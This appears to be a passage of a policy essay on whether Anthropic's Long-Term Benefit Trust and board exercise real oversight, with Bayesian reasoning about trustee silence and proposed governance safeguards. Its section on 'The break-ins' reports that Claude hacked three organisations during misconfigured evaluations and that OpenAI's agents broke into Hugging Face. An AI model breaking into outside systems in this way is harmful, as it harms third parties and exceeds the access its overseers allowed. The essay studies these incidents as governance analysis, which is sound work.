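Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, defended the change by arguing that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. A conscientious trustee could have agreed with him, so the lack of a public objection is weak evidence that the trustees were passive, even if the rewrite was a mistake.

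Under a rule that Anthropic announced with the first version in 2023, the board had to approve the rewrite after consulting the Trust. The board had six members, including Liddell, who had been on it for eleven days. Probably three of the six were Trust appointees, so the board needed at least one of their votes unless someone was absent or the chief executive broke a tie.

The trustees at the time were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. Nobody had to publish their advice, so they could have supported the change or objected unsuccessfully without the public knowing.

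They may also have won something in return. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the new policy gave the trustees a veto over Risk Reports that rely on comparisons with competitors, and in April they gained the right to request an outside review. The trustees may have bargained for these two powers, which they gained in little more than two months, or executives may have granted them to reassure critics. The draft that the company sent to the trustees would help settle this. If the draft lacked the veto, the trustees probably asked for it.

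### The break-ins

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name. Staff found this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward, for several weeks.

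It is less clear who ordered the review of the 141,000 runs. OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so Anthropic's executives may have decided on their own to check whether their models had done something similar. Or a director or trustee may have read the news and asked. An email asking that question, dated before the review began, would be good evidence of active oversight. A good way to look for the overseers' part is to start with Anthropic's posts of 30 July and 31 August, and check who made each decision and when the board and the Trust heard about it.

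The directors and trustees could hardly have spotted break-ins that the people running the tests had apparently missed, so the break-ins themselves are weak evidence against them. Their response matters more. An active board would have asked why nobody noticed for up to three months, and would have wanted to approve the conditions for restarting the tests.

### The decision to list

When Anthropic announced its first draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, it said the filing gave it the option to go public. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

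The law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign its registration statement, and the signature page shows who did. If Anthropic's board still had six members in October, at least four had to sign, including at least one appointed by the Trust. Nearly all directors sign in practice, so a missing name would be worth asking about.

Trustees do not sign, but few corporate decisions could have given them more to examine. A listing exposes the company to daily pressure from the stock market, and this one came with a founder share that helps the founders and employees overrule the Trust. The trustees may have studied the plan and concluded that the money and the stricter disclosure rules outweighed these risks. Executives may instead have told them about it only after making up their minds.

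NDTV Profit found a warning in the prospectus that Anthropic's public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if doing so reduces near-term shareholder value. An active trustee might have insisted on that warning, but any competent lawyer might have done the same, because it makes it harder for investors to complain later.

### The delay in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published eleven days after the listing, called for laws to limit the speed of AI development. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release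 of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) calls the pause the company's first major public decision about a model release since the listing. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. None of the three news reports mentions the board or the Trust, and under the safety policy Amodei probably didn't need approval from either.

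Like OpenAI's pauses, this one is evidence of oversight only if the chief executive would otherwise have gone ahead, but Amodei had been arguing for a slowdown since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer. Stockholders did not obviously object to the delay either, as the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day he announced it.

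Amodei had also defended Anthropic's strategy in October by pointing to costly decisions. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included holding back the company's Mythos model for four months. This too is a chief executive's account of his company's restraint, and it doesn't show whether a trustee urged him to wait.

Anthropic's change of position is more revealing. thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. Five weeks after filing it, Anthropic did so, though only for six weeks. The trustees may have persuaded Amodei, but there are several other possible explanations. In those five weeks, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, and the company told investors it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared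 Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. The company had also just raised $81 billion, which made it easier to wait.

The trustees could still press Amodei on how long Anthropic waits before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for AI companies, but Anthropic itself will try 14. If the company later moves closer to 60, it would be worth finding out who asked for the change.

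### What the trustees have said

Shah, who chairs the Trust, has spoken for it in Anthropic's announcements of new trustees and directors. When Fontaine joined in 2025, Shah said his experience would "help guide Anthropic through the complex challenges of increasingly powerful AI". In January 2026 he said the Trust needed leaders who understood how AI affects the balance of power between nations, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. When Bernanke joined in July, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that the institutions built around AI "will matter as much as the technology itself".

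These remarks explain why the trustees chose someone, but they show little about what the trustees have done. A welcome for a new colleague would be an odd place to describe a disagreement. Still, Shah talks about helping and guiding the company, while the announcement of Bernanke's appointment calls the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", and a check should sometimes stop something. CNA credits the trustees with advice on major decisions but gives no example of it.

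The trustees' commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* is a better source. An interview in which Shah explained what he advised before the February rewrite would be even better.

The trustees may not be free to give such an interview. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement contracts to discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, but the promise does not mention trustees or directors. It would therefore help to check whether the trust agreement limits what trustees may disclose, including after they leave. Bahl and Robinson praised the company's leaders when they left, a month before the rewrite, and that praise would mean more if it were clear that they could have criticised the company.

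### How much silence should count

No trustee is known to have publicly opposed any of the four decisions. This record could come from a trust that settles its objections in private or from one that never objects. An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the record should change their mind, by comparing how likely the record would be if the Trust were active with how likely it would be if the Trust were passive.

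The numbers in this example are invented. Call a trust active if it changes some important decisions, and passive if it changes none. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two are equally likely. Suppose also that a major decision passes without visible disagreement 80% of the time under an active trust and 99% of the time under a passive one. The second figure is not 100% because even a passive trustee might occasionally complain in public.

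If the decisions are independent, an active trust stays quiet through all four with a probability of 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, and a passive one with a probability of 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. The chance that the Trust is active is then:

(0.5 × 0.41) ÷ (0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.96) ≈ 0.30

After four decisions with no public sign of the trust's influence, the observer's estimate of the probability that the trust is active has fallen from 50% to 30%. The next table shows how this estimate depends on how discreet an active trust would be.

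| Chance that an active trust shows no disagreement over one decision | Chance the Trust is active after 4 silent decisions | After 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 30% | 11% |
| 95% | 46% | 40% |
| 99% | 50% | 50% |

If the trustees stayed quiet through four decisions, someone who expects active trustees to speak up half the time should conclude that these trustees are almost certainly passive, while someone who expects active trustees to be as quiet as passive ones should learn nothing. The conclusion also depends on how likely the observer initially thought it was that the trustees were active. In the 80% case, an initial estimate of 80% would fall to 63%, and one of 20% would fall to 10%.

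The table probably exaggerates what ten silent decisions would show, because it treats the decisions as independent. Trustees who keep quiet about one decision may do so because they keep quiet about everything. Suppose that half of all active trusts never disagree in public, while the other half stay quiet 60% of the time. The average is still 80%, but four silent decisions now leave a 37% chance that the Trust is active, and ten leave 36%, compared with 11% if the decisions were independent. After a few silent decisions, the observer has mostly ruled out the outspoken kind of active trust, and more silence hardly helps to distinguish the discreet kind from a passive one.

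We can weigh the November delay in the same way. Amodei wanted to slow down anyway, so suppose a delay was 60% likely with an active trust and 50% likely with a passive one. The delay would then raise the 30% estimate only to about 34%.

### Influence that nobody sees

Defenders of the Trust can reply that good boards do much of their work in private. In the Monday release example, the chief executive might mention the date to Shah two weeks beforehand. Shah asks whether the engineers have fixed the fault that showed up in the failed runs. The chief executive expects the directors to ask the same thing, so he orders the eight-week delay himself. Nobody votes, and he gets the credit in the announcement. Even without that conversation, the safety team might never propose that Monday if the directors had sent back a similar plan the year before.

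On this view, a public quarrel usually means private persuasion has failed. OpenAI's directors confronted their chief executive in public and lost. Executives would also tell trustees less if they expected the press to report their conversations.

This account of private influence is plausible and fits Anthropic's theory of how the Trust works. But anyone could give the same account of trustees who had done nothing. Employees and regulators may worry less about Anthropic because they believe the Trust is watching. If they can't observe its influence, they won't notice if it disappears, for example after two trustees leave or a new chief executive stops calling the others.

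In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The events of 2026 do not show this either. The February rewrite removed a limit on the company's growth, investors bought $81 billion of stock in the listing, and the share price rose after the November delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. An outsider who sees only the final decision cannot easily tell these cases apart.

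The trustees may have influence in private, so we shouldn't conclude that they are idle, but influence the public can't see gives people little reason to rely on them.

### A record that would tell the two apart

The most useful disclosure would be a dated account of what executives planned before consulting the trustees and directors, what advice they received, and what they then did. For the February rewrite, this would mean the draft policy and the trustees' comments on it. Anthropic could publish such accounts a year later, without sensitive details, so that people could speak fairly freely at the time.

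Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of these accounts would show at least one changed decision for 80% of active trusts and 5% of passive ones. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that the Trust was active would raise that estimate to about 87% after seeing a changed decision, or lower it to about 8% after seeing none. Either result would be far more informative than another year without such accounts.

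Executives could game the record by putting something in the first draft that they were happy to give up. An outside reviewer could check whether the original plan was real, for example by finding out whether the company had reserved computing power for it or promised customers a date. The reviewer who already checks each year whether Anthropic follows its safety policy could do this.

A simpler disclosure would list each time the trustees used a formal power, such as requesting an outside review or rejecting a proposed reviewer. The trustees can also decide on their own that the public version of a Risk Report omits too much for readers to judge the risk, which can make an outside review compulsory. Each of these actions should leave a dated document.

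Some entries on the list would be routine. If Anthropic followed its policy, the trustees approved METR before its November review, but they might have approved any reviewer the company suggested. A review that the trustees requested over executives' objections would be much better evidence of real oversight. In May, METR published criticism of the February Risk Report, which gave the trustees an obvious reason to request a review. If the list included no such requests, they should be able to explain why.

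## Design features that make the oversight stronger

Anthropic could give its trustees more power, better information and more security by rewriting its charter, the trust agreement or its contracts with the Trust. The choice of document determines who can later remove a protection. The board can change a company policy by itself, but changing the charter also requires a stockholder vote, and changing a contract normally requires the consent of everyone who signed it. Nine features would each fix a weakness at Anthropic, OpenAI or both, but all have drawbacks and some conflict with each other.

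### Choosing and keeping trustees

Trustees who elect their own successors may choose people who already agree with them. To prevent this, the trust agreement could let outside bodies fill two of the five seats. It might name a national academy of sciences and an association of universities, with substitutes in case either refused. Some bodies would refuse because they would share the blame for an AI company's decisions, and others might pick someone eminent who had never thought about AI. In Tad Friend's *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny* (2016), Altman described a more ambitious version, saying that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governing board, but the company never held such an election.

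Longer terms would help trustees who disagree with their colleagues, because they now need those colleagues' votes to be reappointed each year. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause. A single six-year term would go further, because no trustee would need to be reappointed. The agreement would have to define cause, for example as serious misconduct, long absence or a hidden conflict of interest, and state that how a trustee votes is never cause for removal. However, an honest trustee with poor judgement could then stay for six years. Trust-appointed directors should not get the same protection, because the trustees hold them accountable mainly through the threat of removal.

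The charter could give the trustees 60 days to fill a vacancy like the one Jay Kreps left on the board, after which an outside body would choose from a list of candidates the trustees had prepared in advance. A strict deadline might push the trustees into a bad choice, however. loops urged the Trust to fill the vacancy but did not propose a deadline. Delaware also lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, so the three remaining Trust-appointed directors could share four votes until a fourth joined them. This would keep the Trust's majority at 4–3, but it would give the trustees less reason to fill the seat quickly.

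### Finding out without asking executives

Most of Anthropic's trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere. With two analysts and a lawyer of their own, they could read test results closely and get advice from someone who does not work for the company. A budget of $10 million a year would be less than 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026. The company should pay several years of it in advance, into a fund it cannot take back. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, starting with $130 million in 2019, and Yoshino and Lemos also recommend protected funding for AI overseers. A bigger concern than the money is that the Trust's analysts might hope for better-paid jobs at Anthropic and avoid annoying the people who might hire them.

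The trustees' staff would still need to get information from other people. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to report risks to the companies' boards, regulators and an independent organisation. Jonas Schuett proposed in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that companies set up a team of auditors who report directly to the board.

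Anthropic could write direct access to the directors and trustees into its contracts with outside evaluators such as METR. The evaluators could meet them without executives present, and would send them any finding of serious risk on the same day they sent it to managers. Direct access would increase the risk of leaks, and some employees would use it for ordinary complaints about their managers. But in the example of the Monday release, a tester could tell a trustee on Friday afternoon about the failed runs.

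### Delaying a decision and explaining it

The trustee who got that call could do little before Monday, because the Trust can act only through directors. A power to delay specified decisions would fix this. Since August 2024, Delaware's corporation statute has expressly allowed a company to promise a stockholder not to take particular actions without that stockholder's approval. The Trust is a stockholder, so Anthropic could sign such a contract with it. The contract might cover releasing a model that failed one of the company's own tests for catastrophic risk, handing a model to another organisation, or weakening the safety policy. A majority of trustees could delay each decision once, for up to 60 days, and the directors would then decide.

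A power for trustees to delay a release by two months would be weaker than the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release outright. But it would require less AI expertise, because trustees would only have to judge whether a model's safety needed two more months of review, not whether the model was safe.

A mistaken delay would be expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. If we suppose the delayed model would have raised revenue by 5%, an eight-week delay would cost about $520 million ($16.8 billion × 8/13 × 0.05), though the 5% is an invented figure. Anthropic could afford that, but customers who switched to a rival during the delay might not come back.

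Published reasons and dissents would help outsiders tell active trustees from passive ones. Yoshino and Lemos recommend publishing decisions. The trust agreement could require the trustees to publish each use of a formal power within a year, with their reasons, and let any trustee add a dissent with trade secrets removed. Trustees might then write more carefully and speak less freely. Stockholders' lawyers would also read the dissents, so a trustee might keep a doubt private to avoid having it quoted in a lawsuit.

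### Slowing the override and adding an enforcer

The other features do little if the founders and employees can cancel them in a week. The trust agreement could require two votes at least 90 days apart, and make the company publish the proposal and the trustees' reply before the first vote. It could also state that no vote cancels a delay already in force. Stein-Perlman and loops asked Anthropic to publish the rules for overruling the Trust, and slowing the vote would go further. But the company would have to keep bad trustees for at least three months. Fried and Reiter, who worry about guardians that nobody can remove, would probably find that too long.

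Finally, someone outside the company needs the right to sue when the trustees do nothing. The agreement that settles who can enforce Anthropic's Trust could name a public official or agency, if one accepted the role. OpenAI already answers to two attorneys general. To act before a release, the enforcer would also need prompt notice of serious test failures. But officials have elections to win and other cases to pursue, so they might intervene for the wrong reasons or too late.

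### Thomson Reuters: trustees with outside help

The news agency Reuters has had versions of several of these features for decades. Its owners adopted principles of independence and freedom from bias in 1941. When the company listed in 1984, they set up a separate body of trustees to hold a single "founders share". Despite its name, this share is more like Anthropic's Class T share than Anthropic's founder share, because it is held by trustees rather than founders.

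The trustees could veto some changes to Reuters' constitution and limit any investor to 15% of the shares. In its own history, Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018) credits them with defeating attacks on the agency's independence by refusing to relax that limit.

Outsiders help choose the trustees and can question a weak candidate, but the existing trustees make the appointments. A nomination committee proposes candidates. It includes five trustees, two representatives of Thomson Reuters' board, and representatives of British, Australian and New Zealand press associations. In 2018 it also included two judges from the European Court of Human Rights. The trustees' chair now appoints two committee members after consulting the court, according to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*. The trustees also choose their own chair, and in January 2026 they promoted an existing trustee (Thomson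 Reuters, 2026).

The trustees faced their hardest test in 2007, when the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters. Under the first of the principles, Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, yet the deal would give a majority stake to the Thomson family's investment company, Woodbridge. The trustees agreed because they thought the deal would secure the agency's finances. Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles, and in 2018 the trustees also gained a veto over any sale of the news business. The trustees may well have been right to approve the deal, but the episode shows that trustees with a strong veto can waive the rule it was meant to protect, which is when published reasons would matter most.

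Thomson Reuters must keep its trustees informed of anything likely to affect the Trust Principles, and must let them consult its board before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief. The press associations are parties to the agreement, so outsiders have a contract they can invoke. The trustees don't judge individual complaints. The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) reports that their chairman at the time, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, said they were not a committee that acts as a judge.

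The trustees need to meet only twice a year. That may be enough to guard against a takeover, which usually takes months and happens largely in public, but a company can release a dangerous model between two meetings without the trustees hearing about it.

### Ben & Jerry's: a contract the owner reinterpreted

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and promised to keep an independent board in charge of the ice-cream maker's social mission. The independent directors would choose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only at the written request of a majority of them. They could stop the chief executive from introducing products or approving marketing. Two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense, according to Food Online (2000). On paper, these terms gave the directors more security and more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have.

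The arrangement broke down after Ben & Jerry's board voted to stop sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Unilever sold the local rights to the brand without the directors' consent, and the directors sued in 2022 and settled. According to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*, a judge in a separate case brought by Unilever's investors found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott. Unilever could therefore decline to act on the board's decision.

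In 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza and Donald Trump. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as Magnum in December 2025. Within days, Magnum introduced new eligibility rules for directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted past service. The Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which presents the plaintiffs' side, argues that these rules amounted to removing directors. It also alleges that Magnum changed the quorum rules so that the board could meet without any independent directors. Six of the eight directors left, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Magnum maintains that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit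 challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue, but ruled that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). He allowed the former directors' challenge to the eligibility rules and the claims about missed payments to continue.

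Five days later the company named three new directors. Co-founder Ben Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). By late October the lawsuit was still open, and the board had five independent members, according to Boursorama's *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

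Even if Magnum eventually loses, it will have had a board without most of its critics for a year or more. Anyone drafting rules for an AI company can learn at least three things from this:

- A ban on removal should also cover new eligibility rules, quorum changes and anything else with the same effect. Delaware lets companies set qualifications for directors in their bylaws. Anthropic's founders control most general stockholder votes, so the charter should require the Trust's consent to any new qualification for its directors.
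- The contract should state who can sue over each promise, in whose name, and what a judge can order. A general grant of authority over the mission was not enough for the Ben & Jerry's directors.
- Overseers need their money in advance. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation joined the lawsuit after, by its account, Magnum stopped funding it.

Anthropic's trustees have one advantage over the Ben & Jerry's directors. The Trust holds its own share with its own votes, so it can elect a director without a hostile owner's cooperation. Unilever and then Magnum owned all of Ben & Jerry's and had only promised to restrain themselves.

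### Danish foundations: control that lasts

Nonprofits called industrial foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Nobody owns these foundations, so nobody can sell them or take their profits. A foundation's board must follow the founder's charter. A public agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises most of these foundations. Charter changes need its approval, and it can remove unfit board members.

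Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied industrial foundations for three decades. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and three colleagues compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies under other owners. The foundation-owned companies changed control and replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite Thomsen's research for an estimate that about 60% of such companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Much of that gap may exist because founders usually give foundations companies that have already succeeded.

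Thomsen's earlier work had found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others, which surprised economists who thought a company needed owners with money at stake. To explain this, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). They measured how separate each foundation's board was from its company's management, for example by whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies performed better when the two were more separate. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a separate board judges managers more as an owner would, although well-run foundations might also prefer separation.

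This finding supports Anthropic's rule that trustees do not sit on the board, and gives reason to worry about OpenAI's overlapping boards. But the researchers measured profits and survival, and a company can be profitable and long-lived while harming people outside it. The Danish foundations also own large stakes in their companies, so they lose money when managers do badly. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, which makes OpenAI's foundation the closer match. Danish companies also operate under different laws, and many have employees on their boards.

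Novo Nordisk shows how fast a foundation can act when its control is clear. In October 2025 seven directors, including the chair, announced they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation over the board's composition. Stockholders elected replacements less than four weeks later, and the foundation's chair also became the company's chair. The dispute was about business rather than safety, and sharing a chair reduced the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen had found useful. Even so, no AI company's overseers have yet replaced most of a board and made the change last.

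### Where the features conflict

Protecting trustees from removal also makes it harder to deal with bad ones. In the Ben & Jerry's case, Magnum claims that the former chair, Anuradha Mittal, treated people abusively and appointed friends to the board. Her counsel calls this character assassination, and no court has decided who is right. Only her fellow directors could request her removal, so the contract gave the owner no fair way to deal with her if the claims were true. But the owner was able to force her out anyway, even if the claims were false. A neutral tribunal would have helped in either case, and a trust agreement could send removal disputes to one.

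Outside appointers may have political aims. If a federal department had chosen two of the five trustees before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, it could have picked people who would press Anthropic to give way. Universities and scientific academies are safer, but many depend on government grants. Giving each seat to a different body, preferably in more than one country, would limit the harm any one of them could do, but it would require more negotiation and make appointments slower.

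A veto can also make executives hide information. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explain why in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but also gives it more reasons to interfere. The chief executive may therefore share less with a stricter board, which is more likely to interfere.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how this could cancel the benefit of a veto. The overseers' success is the share of dangerous releases they hear about multiplied by the share of those they stop.

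| Arrangement | Hear about | Stop, once they know | Stop overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Veto, with information from executives | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Veto, with direct access to testers | 80% | 90% | 72% |

In this example, the veto alone makes things worse, but it makes them much better when the overseers can reach staff and evaluators without going through the executives. The Ben & Jerry's plaintiffs describe something like the second row. They allege that a Unilever executive told the brand's chief executive to limit the board's access to management. A company that gives its trustees the power to delay should therefore give them direct access to staff and evaluators first, or at the same time. A temporary delay also gives executives less reason to hide things than a permanent veto would.

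### Whether internal rules are enough without law

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came to doubt internal oversight after serving as OpenAI directors. In *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves* (2024), an essay for The Economist, they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments must regulate AI companies. On this view, better governing documents would not have saved their decision to dismiss Altman, because employees and investors could still have left.

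Law can also bind competitors, which no trustee can do. In the Monday example, a trustee can answer the argument about the less careful rival only by accepting the loss. If the law made both companies pass the same test, that argument would mostly disappear.

The opposing view is that law moves too slowly to replace overseers inside the company. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments lack the speed and technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. They proposed that governments set required outcomes and license private regulators, and that each company choose one to supervise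 it. Those regulators might compete for customers by being lenient, so the government would have to be ready to revoke licences.

Toner and McCauley are more convincing on incentives and the sceptics of law on speed, but neither argument is a reason to rely on law alone or internal oversight alone. A legislature can't anticipate each test result, but it can require that overseers see the results, forbid the company to dismiss them for acting on what they see, and apply the same duty to every rival. Denmark does part of this for its foundations, where each board makes the decisions and a public agency checks that the board remains fit to serve and follows the charter.

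### What Anthropic and OpenAI have

Where the table tells readers to check a document, the public descriptions leave the point open.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside bodies appoint some overseers | No, trustees elect trustees | No, the foundation's board chooses its own members |
| Long terms, removal only for cause | No, one-year terms | Check the foundation's bylaws |
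| Deadline for filling vacancies | None known | None known for ordinary vacancies |
| Own staff, budget and counsel | Check the trust agreement | The foundation has its own assets; check who works for the committee |
| Direct access to evaluators and employees | Partial: a right to request information, but no reported direct line to METR | Partial: access to staff, research and models, within limits the foundation's board can settle |
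| Power to delay named decisions | Very limited: a veto over certain Risk Reports | Yes, the safety committee can stop a release |
| Published reasons and dissents | A yearly commentary, with no known dissents | No, committee proceedings are confidential |
| Slow, public override | Founders and employees can overrule the Trust; check the trust agreement for timing and notice | Partial: 21 days' notice to California before major changes, but not to the public |
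| Enforcement by a public official | Not for the mission; California can enforce the published safety framework | Yes, two attorneys general |
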